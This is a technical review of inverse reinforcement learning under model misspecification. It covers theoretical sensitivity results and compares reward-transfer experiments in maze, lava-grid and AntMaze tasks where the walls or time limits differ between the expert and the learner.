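1. Compute the state distribution that learner and opponent together produce in the learner's environment.
2. Raise the reward of states where they spend less time than the expert did, and lower the reward of states where they spend more.
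3. Under the new reward, find the best policy for the learner and the worst for the opponent.

After training, the learner acts without the opponent. In the three-state example, an opponent of strength 0.1 takes the bad action a tenth of the time, which reproduces the expert's failures. The learner can then always take the good action, and its loss falls from 1.8 to 0.

The general guarantee is less encouraging because it adds 2(1 − α) · R_max/(1 − γ)² to the standard method's bound, and this term grows as the opponent gets stronger. Viano and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that a well-chosen opponent gives the better bound when no policy can match the expert.

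They tested the algorithm on four grid worlds and an "object world", where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. At a noise level of 0.1, one step in ten sent the agent to a random cell. The expert's noise ranged from 0 to 0.2, the learner's from 0 to 0.1, and the opponent's strength from 0.05 to 0.2. As the expert's noise rose above the learner's, the standard method earned less and less reward, while the robust method earned nearly as much as a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert's noise was low, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. In a continuous grid world, the robust method again did better, averaged over five runs.

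The main plots show the robust method at the opponent strength that performed best, and a learner would need to know the true reward to choose the strength this way. The tests also never closed a route. The largest mismatch was only about 0.4, a fifth of that for a wall, and it came from noise that affected every cell a little.

The method is poorly suited to cases where the expert's route is closed to the learner. Viano and colleagues recommend an opponent strength of about d/2, which is 1 for a wall. At that strength, the opponent would choose every action and the learner would have no influence on training. The opponent is also limited to the learner's actions, so it could not enter the upper corridor either. The method helps when the expert worked under worse conditions than the learner, but a wall makes the learner's conditions worse than the expert's.

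*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses a similar game for learners that have only recordings. An adversary picks dynamics within a set distance of the expert's, and the learner picks the policy whose actions are closest to the expert's in the states the expert would visit under those dynamics. This may help a robot that gets knocked off course. In the closed maze, though, the expert's policy would push at the wall, and a learner that copied it would get a perfect score.

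### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Assuming the wrong dynamics is one of several ways a learner can model an expert incorrectly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats all of these errors in one framework. A behavioural model is a function that turns a reward into a policy, and it includes the assumed dynamics and discount factor. The expert's policy comes from a model g, but the algorithm assumes a model f. If the true reward is r*, the algorithm finds a reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r*).

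They call f *ε-robust* to g if every such r̂ is within ε of r*. The definition also requires that f identifies rewards to within ε when f is correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can. The algorithm sees the expert's action probabilities but not where the actions led, so the impossible step from S to U1 does not arise. A forbidden action would still be a problem, because f could not produce the expert's policy.

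To measure the distance between two rewards, Skalse and Abate first remove the parts that don't affect how each reward ranks policies, such as shaping. They then scale both rewards to the same length and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.7 if the rewards are unrelated.

They prove that if the assumed dynamics are wrong for even one state-action pair, none of the standard behavioural models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The maze shows why the threshold is 0.5. Suppose two experts both want to reach G, but one would like bumping into a wall at S and the other would hate it. The open maze has no wall there, so they behave identically and the algorithm infers the same reward for both. In the closed maze, if these feelings are strong enough, the two experts rank policies in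 nearly opposite ways, so their rewards are nearly 1 apart. The inferred reward must therefore be about 0.5 or more away from at least one expert's true reward.

A smaller change in the dynamics can have the same effect. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, the expert moves on a slippery grid, where trying to go right moves it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. The reward depends on how the agent actually moves, and moving straight up or down earns 0.

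| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up-right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Down-right | 1 | 1 |
| Up-left | −1 | −3 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Down-left | −1 | −1 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so a learner cannot distinguish the two rewards from any recording made there. On firm ground, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

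The same theorem holds for errors in the discount factor, however small. Suppose a detour gives a reward of 900 on entry and −1,000 one step later. With γ = 0.9 the two cancel out, but with γ = 0.91 the detour has a net value of −10, which could be enough to change the best route.

These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. The examples use rewards for bumping into walls, or large rewards that almost cancel, and a narrower reward class could exclude both. Skalse and Abate suggest narrowing the class, but warn that it must still contain the true reward. Viano and colleagues consider only state-only rewards, which excludes rewards for bumping into walls. They also measure lost reward instead of the distance between reward functions, so their bound does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem.

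Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems concerns small errors in the observed policy. An expert with a very weak preference for G and one with a very weak aversion to it both act almost at random, so a tiny error can make one look like the other. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size after removing any shaping should help. If the shaping is left in, the requirement does not help, because shaping can make a reward large even when the preference is weak. If rewards also have a maximum size, the Boltzmann model is continuous and assigns a different policy to every ranking, so a small enough error in the policy can cause only a small error in the reward.

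An algorithm can misjudge how random a Boltzmann-rational expert is and still infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly, as Skalse and Abate showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In general, the Boltzmann model is robust to exactly those errors that amount to giving the expert a slightly different reward.

### A more optimistic result

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that when actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of recordings, an expert who is very close to the assumed model but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This expert deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which they argue is unlikely in practice.

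Their positive result describes the reward by parameters θ and assumes that only one setting fits the data best. It also assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward in θ by at least a fixed amount c, a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Then, on average over recordings,

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb E_{s}\,D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s)\big)$$

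where θ̃ is the inferred parameter, π* is the expert's policy and π̃ is the model's prediction for the true reward. D_KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. Here Hong and colleagues average it over the states the expert visits. As the model improves, the bound on the reward error shrinks in proportion.

If the expert and the model differ only in their dynamics, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the distance d that Viano and colleagues use. For the wall, with three actions and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1,200. The actual divergence can be far smaller: it is about 0.006 for an entropy-regularised expert with a bonus of strength 1, because the wall changes only the choice at S, where such an expert acts almost at random anyway.

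Strong log-concavity, as stated, fails in our maze. The only action at G is to wait, which has probability 1 under every reward, so the logarithm of that probability doesn't curve. Requiring the curvature only on average over the recorded states would probably be enough. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

In the experiments, the unknown reward was a single number. In three grid worlds it was the value of the goal, and the simulated expert either underestimated how often moves went in an unintended direction or gave too little weight to future rewards. In a lunar lander game it was the position of the landing pad. The reward error grew steadily as the divergence increased.

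Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the lander game, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. They trained a clone on these recordings to stand in for the human policy. They then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the clone, and the reward error fell as it got closer. This is a favourable test, since each step mixed in more of the correct model.

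### What separates the two results

Much of the disagreement comes from the reward class. Skalse and Abate allow any function of state, action and next state, which includes rewards that we cannot infer from the recordings. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and it is false in our maze if each cell can have its own reward. The assumption is much more plausible when the reward has only one unknown number, such as the position of a landing pad.

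They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing the best policy, while changing the rewards from slightly positive to slightly negative moves them only a little but reverses every preference. This is a serious problem for a general reward function, but less so for the position of a landing pad, where the distance has a direct meaning.

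Neither result guarantees that the learner will do well in a new maze. Hong and colleagues say they cannot bound the loss in performance without knowing the test environment, because some dynamics magnify the effect of small errors in the reward.

More recent work has not settled the disagreement, but it helps show which errors are manageable. In November 2026, Villin and colleagues extended their transfer guarantee to an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal or more random than the algorithm assumes. The inferred reward then transfers about as well as the expert's own mistaken reward would, apart from the usual sampling error. This agrees with Skalse and Abate, who found that slight differences in the expert's reward are harmless. The extended guarantee does not cover an algorithm that is wrong about the dynamics, or an expert who always goes up.

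*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an algorithm with the wrong behavioural model can still recover a well-defined reward. This may not be the expert's reward, so a precise estimate is not evidence that the model was right.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the connection between behaviour and reward from data instead of assuming it, and cites Skalse and Abate's result as a reason for doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier proved that an algorithm generally cannot infer both the reward and the behavioural model from behaviour alone, so this approach needs other evidence, such as examples in which the reward is known. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the expert's policy stays fixed, so the algorithm can also learn from a person who is still practising.

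A learner can know the expert's maze perfectly and still be wrong about what the expert believed. For example, an expert who wrongly thinks the lower corridor is closed will always go up, even if they don't care which way they go. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore treats an agent's model of the world as something that behaviour only partly reveals.

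## Maze tests in which the wall moves after the reward is learned

Researchers can also test directly whether an inferred reward still works after the maze changes. Fu and colleagues introduced a widely used five-step test alongside AIRL, their method for separating the reward from its shaping.

1. Train an expert on the true reward in a maze with one wall, and record it.
2. Give the recordings to the learning algorithm, which also practises in that maze but never sees the true reward.
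3. Freeze the reward it has learned. Then move the wall so that it closes the expert's route and opens another.
4. Train a new policy in the changed maze on the frozen reward, with no new recordings.
5. Score the new policy by the true reward.

The score should be compared with that of an imitation policy from the first maze, run unchanged in the second, and that of a policy trained in the second maze on the true reward. This last score shows how well the training algorithm does when the reward is correct.

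In the two-corridor maze, an experimenter would learn a reward from an expert who takes the upper corridor, then close that corridor and give the learner only that reward.

### The point-mass maze

The agent in Fu and colleagues' test is a point mass that moves in two dimensions towards a goal. During training it has to go round the left side of a wall. In the test maze the left side is closed, so the agent has to go round the right.

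Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAN-GCL, a related method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. They tested each method with a state-only reward and with a state-action reward. They also ran an unchanged policy from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against an ordinary discriminator and does not produce a usable reward. The scores are averages over five runs. All are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

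Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. AIRL with a state-action reward failed because its reward favoured the route from the first maze. The GAIL policy scored −29.9. GAN-GCL scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

GAN-GCL learned poor rewards even for the original task, so its scores are weak evidence about transfer. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is more useful because they differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action.

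A frozen reward may fail to penalise early mistakes when a new policy is trained on it, a problem that doesn't arise in ordinary imitation. The discriminator only has to distinguish the expert from the learner's current policy, and late in training that policy is already good, so the discriminator no longer needs to penalise those mistakes. In the two-corridor maze, once the learner always goes up, its data no longer include waiting at S, and the reward for waiting there can drift upwards unnoticed. A new policy in the changed maze starts untrained and may wait there again. Fu and colleagues therefore trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one, which they say reduces the problem somewhat.

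### Why agents went back to the blocked side

The GAIL policy maps the agent's current state to a movement, and near the start that movement is to the left. Moving the wall does not change the policy, so the agent still heads for a passage that is no longer there.

A state-action reward leads to the same mistake even though the new policy is free to learn something else. Such a reward can encode how likely the expert was to take each action, so moving left near the start earns a high reward and moving right earns a low one. The new policy is then penalised for the first steps of the only open route, and further training on the same reward will not correct this. AIRL's shaping term could in principle capture the preference for moving left, but if the reward term can depend on actions, the preference can end up in either term.

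A state-only reward cannot favour an action directly, but it can still be wrong in places the expert never visited, such as the lower corridor of the two-corridor maze. The expert also had no reason to visit the passage on the right of the point-mass maze, yet the learned reward worked there.

The form of the reward probably helped AIRL when the wall moved. Fu and colleagues used a linear function for its reward term and a two-layer neural network for the shaping term. If the inputs are the agent's coordinates, a linear reward can only rise steadily in one direction. It cannot penalise the right-hand passage alone or favour a path that bends round a wall, so a preference learned on the left also applies on the right. Fu and colleagues also weighted randomness ten times as heavily in the maze as in their walking and swimming tasks, which may have spread the training data more widely. A reward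 with a separate value for each place would be a harder test of the same idea.

### Replications with other algorithms

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) introduces EAIRL, a method designed to learn a reward that can depend on actions and still transfer, because many real tasks penalise effort. EAIRL replaces AIRL's freely learned shaping term with *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent's choice of action affects the next state. The learner's policy also earns a bonus for reaching states with high empowerment.

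Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) designed *OPIRL* to reduce the amount of practice the learner needs. AIRL normally learns *on-policy*, meaning only from what the current policy does, while OPIRL learns *off-policy*, so it can reuse stored experience from earlier policies. Their 16 demonstrations had varied goal positions, so the reward also had to work for more than one goal.

Both groups ran five random seeds. The last column gives the distance from a policy trained on the true reward in the same paper.

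| Study | What was carried over | Score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qureshi and colleagues | EAIRL reward | −7.01 | 2.0 |
| | AIRL reward, state-only | −8.07 | 3.1 |
| | AIRL reward, state-action | −19.28 | 14.3 |
| Hoshino and colleagues | OPIRL reward | −14.4 | 6.0 |
| | DAC policy, unchanged | −32.1 | 23.7 |
| | OPOLO policy, unchanged | −36.0 | 27.6 |
| | AIRL reward | −44.4 | 36.0 |
| | f-IRL reward | −120.0 | 111.6 |

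(DAC and OPOLO are off-policy imitation methods. f-IRL infers a reward by matching the expert's state distribution.)

Raw scores from different papers are not comparable. The true-reward policy scored −4.98 for Qureshi and colleagues and −8.4 for Hoshino and colleagues, so an AIRL policy that scored below it in the first paper would have scored slightly above it in the second.

Qureshi and colleagues' results confirm the original finding about AIRL, since the state-action version fell short by more than four times as much as the state-only one. But EAIRL did best with a state-action reward, which AIRL's theory gives no reason to expect. If the learner matched the expert exactly, the discriminator would still contain the expert's preference for the left, and removing empowerment from it would not remove that preference, because empowerment differs from a state's value. Qureshi and colleagues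 credit the empowerment bonus, which they say stops the policy from settling too early into a narrow copy of the recordings. They may be right, but the benefit would then come from how the algorithm trains, not from any guarantee about the reward it finds.

The two papers' results differ most for AIRL itself, which nearly matched the reference in one and fell 36 points short in the other. Differences in their settings could explain this. Hoshino and colleagues trained rewards for only 500,000 steps, to avoid overfitting to the current policy. AIRL learns slowly, and in the same paper it failed to match the expert on any of seven standard robot tasks within a million steps. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that AIRL had too little training and did not recover a good reward in the first maze. The varied goals may also have made the task harder. Their formulas also allow the reward to depend on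 the action, and if their AIRL runs did the same, the failure is what we would expect from the original test. Because the papers differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from the scores which difference mattered.

The table also shows that a learned reward can be worse than no reward. Both unchanged policies beat AIRL and f-IRL, just as the unchanged GAIL policy beat GAN-GCL in the original test. A policy that heads for a closed passage at least stays near the expert's route, but training on a wrong reward can take the agent anywhere. f-IRL looks for a reward that makes the learner spend time where the expert did, including in the left-hand passage, which may partly explain why it did so badly.

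### High variance and the choice of training algorithm

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) combines AIRL's discriminator with the off-policy algorithm SAC and a state-only reward. The agent completed the shifted maze, but its performance varied a lot across ten seeds. Policies trained on the true reward scored almost the same with the wall in either position (−7.37 and −7.33), so moving the wall did not make the maze itself harder.

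Part of the variation may arise because Arnob continued training the policy from the first maze, which had already learned the old route and explored little, rather than training a new one from scratch. Replacing the policy network with a weighted combination of eight simpler policies reduced the variation. Retraining only the combination's weights did not solve the new maze.

Arnob then had an expert agent move for a random number of steps between 0 and 100, and started the learner where the expert stopped. Performance improved and varied less, even though the method for learning the reward was the same, so some of the earlier shortfall came from the search for a route rather than from the reward. The result also fits the theory of reset distributions, since Arnob describes these starts as states that an agent should visit in the new maze. But if the expert had trained in the new maze, the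 learner got help that it isn't supposed to have in this test.

Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer in such studies to the use of SAC while the reward is being learned. An earlier section explained why their proof does not establish this, but they also ran experiments. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they learned the reward with PPO, which is on-policy, and then used SAC to train the policy in the new maze. They tested three pairs of mazes:

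- a single wall that switches sides, as in the original test;
- the same single-wall maze for training, and a more complicated layout called PointMaze-Multi for the test;
- another complicated layout, PointMaze-Double, for training, and PointMaze-Multi for the test.

The last two pairs are a useful addition because a reward that works when one wall switches sides might still fail when the whole layout changes. Zhang and colleagues report better transfer with their combination than with the alternatives. Their later paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a different reason for the same advice. They argue that off-policy learning makes the reward less stable because the stored experience comes from policies other than the current one.

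The other replications support this only in part. AIRL did well in the original test, where all the methods used an on-policy algorithm. However, OPIRL, which learns its reward off-policy with a bonus for randomness, came much closer to the reference than anything else in its table, and Arnob's version with SAC also completed the maze. Both methods also train the learner on the reward term alone, without the shaping and policy terms that AIRL adds. The reward they freeze has therefore already trained one policy successfully, while AIRL's reward term is first used alone to train a policy in the new maze. This difference may matter as much as the choice between PPO and SAC.

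### Lava crossings

In *oIRL*, Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020) used grid worlds in which a row of lava separates the agent from the goal. The row has one gap, in the middle during training and at the right-hand end in the test. A second task, FlowerMaze, changes a barrier inside a maze. Their method divides a policy into *options*, smaller policies that each run for several steps and have their own learned reward. For example, one option might reach the gap and another might go on to the goal.

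An agent that reaches the goal after n steps earns 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n_max is the step limit, and an agent that fails earns 0. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Policy | Lava crossing | FlowerMaze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| oIRL, two options | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| oIRL, four options | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Trained on the true reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More options helped in both tasks, but these scores do not measure the quality of a reward. Venuto and colleagues skipped the fourth step of the design by running the trained policy on the new grid without retraining it. The closest counterpart to their test in the point-mass maze is the unchanged GAIL policy, which failed.

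An unchanged policy did much better at the lava crossing. AIRL averaged 0.64 there, and since a success earns less than 1, it must have reached the goal at least 64% of the time. One possible reason is that the agent sees the cells around it, as is usual in this family of grid worlds. A policy could then learn to look for the gap wherever it is, which it couldn't do from the agent's coordinates alone. FlowerMaze is harder to interpret, because a score of 0.11 could come from a few quick successes or many slow ones.

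### A hundred random mazes

All the tests so far learn the reward in a single maze. Villin and colleagues instead tested their method for choosing where the expert demonstrates on sets of 100 mazes with randomly placed walls. Some mazes were almost empty, and in others the walls cut off the goals completely. Each maze had 49 cells and five actions (four moves and waiting). All the mazes in a set shared a starting cell and three goal cells, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1.

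The reward had 245 separate values, one for each action in each cell, without the simplifying structure of a linear function. After each demonstration, Villin and colleagues fitted the reward to all the recordings so far, computed the best policy for it in every maze, and measured the loss in the maze where that policy did worst. They repeated the experiment with 20 seeds.

When the algorithm chose the most informative maze from the start, 20 demonstrations reduced the worst loss to the level that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. Taking them in turn used one demonstration from each of 100 mazes. The active method visited at most 20 of these, so at least 80 contributed no recordings to its result, which is strong evidence of transfer to new wall positions.

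The version with a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one, so Villin and colleagues suggest that the warm-up was longer than necessary.

The active method often chose unsolvable mazes. This makes sense for an entropy-regularised expert, which earns a bonus for acting randomly. If the walls cut off every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert acts at random, which shows that the cells it can reach are all worth the same. An expert that can reach a goal shows much less about those cells, because it spends most of its time heading to the goal or waiting there.

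The equivalent in the two-corridor maze would be to wall off G from both corridors. The expert would then sometimes wander into the lower corridor, which would rule out a hidden penalty on its cells.

However, the trick depends on the kind of expert. An expert that only maximises reward has no reason to wander when every goal is out of reach. It could stand still, and so could a person who sees that the task is impossible. The recording would then reveal very little about the rest of the maze.

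### How much of the score comes from the reward

These tests are good at detecting a bad reward because the reward is frozen. It cannot adapt to the new maze, and the learner gets no new recordings to compensate for the reward's faults. If, with the same algorithm and amount of practice, a policy trained on the true reward reaches the goal and one trained on the frozen reward does not, the frozen reward is the likely cause.

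This reasoning depends on the search being easy, as it is in these mazes. The point-mass agent has to get round one wall, and policies trained on the true reward did so reliably. In the lava grids, training on the true reward gave a perfect score to two decimal places, even though the agent earned nothing until it reached the goal. Villin and colleagues calculated the best policy for each maze, so no search was needed.

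The tests therefore provide little evidence about the exploration problem. In the tree with a million leaves, every reward, including the true one, would score low on a frozen-reward test, so the test could not distinguish between them. Arnob's experiment with different starting states suggests that search can affect the score even in a small maze. Repeating it with the true reward would help show how much of the improvement came from easier search and how much from avoiding places where the learned reward was wrong.

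## Maze tests in which the learner trains with the expert's route blocked

In the tests described so far, the learner trained in the expert's maze, and the wall moved only after it had finished learning the reward. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues blocked the expert's route from the start. Their learner has recordings from an open maze but never trains there. Like the learner in the two-corridor maze, it has to learn a reward and find a route different from the expert's at the same time.

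They ran two experiments of this kind, both in AntMaze. In one, a block fills a cell on the expert's route, and in the other, episodes end too soon for the learner to finish the route. According to Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze*, the AntMaze tasks are the same as those of a point-mass maze, except that a four-legged robot replaces the point. The robot has to learn to walk before it can find out where a corridor leads, so a learner can fail before it ever has to choose a route.

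### The blocked corridor

The two mazes differ in two cells, A and D.

```
  Expert's maze      Learner's maze

   # # # # #          # # # # #
   # A B C #          # # B C #
   # R # G #          # R # G #
   # # E F #          # D E F #
   # # # # #          # # # # #
```

R is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall. The expert goes up from R to A, right to B and C, and down to G. In the learner's maze, A is blocked and the cell below R is open, so the learner has to go down to D, right to E and F, and up to G. Both routes take four moves and share only R and G. Each maze also has a dead end beyond the goal (E and F for the expert, B and C for the learner).

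The expert earns 1.0 for solving its maze by the upper route, while the learner can earn at most 0.9 by the lower one. Slides by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues plot the scores from 0 to 100, so a perfect learner would presumably score 90.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues trained an expert by reinforcement learning in the expert's maze and recorded 100,000 of its state-action pairs. They then trained a second agent in the learner's maze and recorded 100,000 of its pairs as the offline data. The paper treats this second agent's policy as the best realizable policy.

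The experiment compares five methods.

| Method | Where training episodes start | Recordings it uses |
|---|---|---|
| MM | R, the true start | Expert's, for the reward |
| FILTER | States the expert visited | Expert's, for the reward and the starts |
| GUITAR | States the second agent visited | Expert's for the reward, second agent's for the starts |
| Clone of the expert | No practice | Expert's |
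| Clone of both agents | No practice | Both |

MM, the moment-matching method from Swamy and colleagues' 2021 paper, is a conventional form of inverse reinforcement learning. MM, FILTER and GUITAR use the same expert data, settings and underlying algorithm, so any difference between them should come from the starting states. FILTER and GUITAR begin every episode from a recorded state (α = 1). GUITAR mixes the two sets of recorded states in the theory, but in these tests it uses only the second agent's.

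Training in the maze ran for up to 1.25 million steps, with ten random seeds. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues present the results as learning curves. MM and FILTER failed, and the researchers describe GUITAR as the "only interactive algorithm" that solved the task. They exclude the two clones from this comparison by saying "interactive", but elsewhere in the paper they describe cloning as consistently poor under misspecification.

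The curves show the *interquartile mean*, which drops roughly the best and worst quarter of the runs and averages the rest. This keeps one lucky or unlucky seed from distorting the result. But two successful MM runs out of ten could also disappear from the curve, so the curves show how each method usually performs and don't rule out occasional success.

### Why the clones and FILTER would be expected to fail

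The clone of the expert has learned to go up from R, where it meets the block. The other clone learns from recordings that go up from R half the time and down the other half. Cloning minimises the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one, so when similar states have different recorded actions, the policy learns something close to their average. A point that averages "up" and "down" stays still. An ant's actions are forces on its joints, so averaging the actions from two ways of walking may not make it walk.

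FILTER has the same problem that PSDP had when it trained from the expert's states in the two-corridor maze. The learner can still reach G from B or C, so it gets better at finishing the expert's route even though it cannot get onto that route from the start.

FILTER's starting states have another fault. Some of them are inside A, which the expert walked through but which is solid in the learner's maze. If the expert moved at a steady speed from R to G, about a quarter of its recorded positions are inside the block. On the AntMaze tasks, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues placed the learner directly in recorded states instead of having a cloned policy walk it there, and they do not mention removing the impossible positions in their account of the settings. If a robot starts inside a wall, a physics simulator will usually throw it out or leave it stuck, and the robot learns little either way.

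This affects the size of FILTER's disadvantage, but FILTER would probably do worse either way. Without the impossible starts, it would still spend most of its practice in the upper corridor. It would also have some starts at R, where the expert began, but MM used those same starts without success.

### A discriminator that sees only the x-position

In the blocked maze, the discriminator for all three interactive methods receives only the ant's x-position, which is how far across the maze it is from left to right. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues reason that the expert and the learner both have to cross the maze in this direction, though their routes may differ in y-position.

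A simplified version of the maze shows the effect of giving the discriminator only x. The agent moves one cell per step, and an episode lasts ten steps. The expert spends one step each at R, A, B and C, and six at G, which makes two steps in the left column, one in the middle and seven in the right. A learner that takes the lower route without delay has the same column counts. Any reward that depends only on x therefore gives both the same total, so the value of the game between the reward player and the learner is 0. If the discriminator received the whole position, the reward player could put a reward of 1 on each of A, B and C, and the value would be 3.

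Restricting the discriminator's view therefore rules out rewards for being in the expert's corridor, which accounted for the whole worst-case gap in the two-corridor maze. This is a sensible way to narrow the reward class, but the experimenters knew that the corridor was unimportant and built that knowledge into the discriminator. It isn't in the recordings, so the experiment cannot show that a learner with a blocked route can work out for itself which parts of the expert's behaviour to ignore.

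The scoring rule, like the restriction, depends on the ant's x-position, and an ant solves the maze when x reaches 4.0. In the standard version of these mazes, cells are four units wide and the ant starts at x = 0. If Espinosa-Dice and colleagues kept those settings, x = 4.0 is in the middle column, and an ant that gets from R through D to E has already solved the maze without going near G.

The true reward is 1.0 for the upper route and 0.9 for the lower one, and no function of x can express that difference. Strictly speaking, the true reward is therefore outside the reward class, although GUITAR's theory assumes it is inside. The mismatch does no harm in this maze because the learner has only one way across.

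The price of the restriction is that the reward cannot guide the ant's first move. R and D are in the same column, so they earn the same reward, and an ant at R has no immediate reason to go down. It may even have a slight reason not to. Once the reward player has learned to pay more for larger x, an ant inside R earns a bit more by leaning to the right, against the wall that separates R from G. Only after it turns the corner from D towards E does the reward keep rising. (The last move, from F to G, leaves x unchanged too, but the scoring rule doesn't require that move.)

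GUITAR makes up for this by starting the learner at states from the second agent's recordings, which are spread along the whole route, including the stretch between R and D. A learner that starts at the corner is rewarded as soon as it moves right. When it starts slightly higher up, it only has to go down a short way to reach a place it has already learned is valuable, and the same process repeats from starting states closer and closer to R. MM always starts at R and has to cover the whole stretch before it gets any reward.

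### The 50-step limit

The other experiment differs from the blocked maze in much more than the type of obstacle. It uses the ordinary U-shaped AntMaze, in which the ant walks along one hallway, round a bend and back along a second. The expert and learner have the same maze and body, but the learner's episodes end after 50 steps, which is too few to reach the second half. The learner can still reach a less valuable goal.

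| | Blocked corridor | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | 100,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
| GUITAR's starting states | From an agent trained in the learner's maze | From the expert's policy, cut off at the limit |
| What the discriminator sees | x-position only | Everything the agent observes |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Steps shown | 1.25 million | 250,000 |
| Reported result | Only GUITAR solves it, among the interactive methods | GUITAR learns faster than FILTER |

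GUITAR's advantage is smaller here, mainly because the learner can still follow the expert's route step by step until the episode ends. This hardly counts as misspecification under the definition in the first section, because the learner can play the expert's policy but has less time to do so.

The learned reward also leads the learner in the right direction. A discriminator with a full view will reward the second hallway because the expert spent time there and the learner didn't. The learner can't reach the second hallway in time, but heading for it takes the learner along the first hallway, where it should go anyway. In the blocked maze, however, a discriminator with a full view could reward A, and an ant that tried to get there from R would walk into the block.

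FILTER's unreachable starts are therefore a waste of practice more than an obstacle. If half of the expert's recorded states were in the second hallway, half of FILTER's episodes would begin in places the learner will never see in the test, and it might need about twice as many steps to learn the first hallway. That would make for a slower curve but not a failure. (Espinosa-Dice and colleagues warn that training in unreachable states can also harm behaviour in reachable ones. This could happen if a single neural network has to serve both.)

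An earlier version of the paper presents this experiment as a test of learning under a safety constraint. Its example is a person who washes dishes and uses the stove while demonstrating kitchen tasks to a robot that has to keep away from stoves. A time limit is an imperfect substitute for such a rule, because a faster ant could enter the second hallway within 50 steps. FILTER's learner also starts many of its episodes in that hallway, which a real safety rule would not allow.

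Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that GUITAR's advantage grows with the extent of the misspecification across the two experiments, as the theory of reset distributions would predict. But the experiments also differ in the maze, the discriminator, the source of the starting states and the length of training, so they cannot isolate the effect of misspecification. A better test would vary the obstacle and keep everything else fixed, for example by raising the time limit from 50 steps to 100 and then 200.

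The time-limit experiment shows a smaller effect, but it is more informative about whether to leave out expert states that the learner can't reach. GUITAR's starting states there are the expert's with the unreachable part removed, so nobody had to train a second agent in the learner's maze, and the discriminator got no special help. The speed-up suggests that leaving out unreachable states is worthwhile when someone knows which they are. Doing so would probably not have made FILTER succeed in the blocked maze. Only A is closed there, and starting from B, C and G would still have taught the learner little about the way from R through D.

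### Whether exploration explains the failures

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write that MM and FILTER did badly in the blocked maze "likely" because exploration was difficult. They point out that inverse reinforcement learning can typically solve the ordinary U-shaped maze, so the block must have caused the poor results.

The difficulty in the blocked maze does not come from the number of possible routes. R has a single open neighbour, and there is no fork before G, whereas in the tree with a million leaves a learner fails because it has too many branches to try. The ordinary U-shaped maze has no forks either, and its route is longer, at six moves compared with four in the blocked maze. An ant that could already walk would have a good chance of getting round the corner at D just by wandering.

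The block changed the guidance the learner gets on the way. In the ordinary maze, the expert's recordings cover the learner's route, so the discriminator can reward each bit of progress along it. In the blocked maze, the recordings cover another route and the discriminator receives only x, so the learner gets no reward for progress on the first stretch. This could fairly be called an exploration problem, but the experimenters' choice of discriminator helped create it. A discriminator with the full view would have created a different exploration problem, since it could penalise the learner for entering D, where the expert never went.

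MM may also have failed because the ant had to learn to walk. On the larger AntMaze tasks, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first trained each learner for 10,000 steps by cloning the expert. They skipped this step in the blocked maze and the time-limit test because of the strong misspecification. This was reasonable, since a cloned ant would set off towards the block. But it would also have been able to walk, and practice might have corrected its direction more easily than it could teach the whole skill. MM's failure may therefore reflect the difficulty of learning to walk from R without a useful reward as much as the difficulty of finding the lower corridor.

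All three interactive methods use a version of TD3+BC, which combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a cloning term that pulls the policy towards the actions in its training data. The published settings for the blocked maze do not specify which data this term used. If it used the expert's actions, it pulled every learner towards the block. If GUITAR's version used the second agent's actions, GUITAR received part of the solution as well as its starting states. Neither problem arises if the term used only the learner's own past actions.

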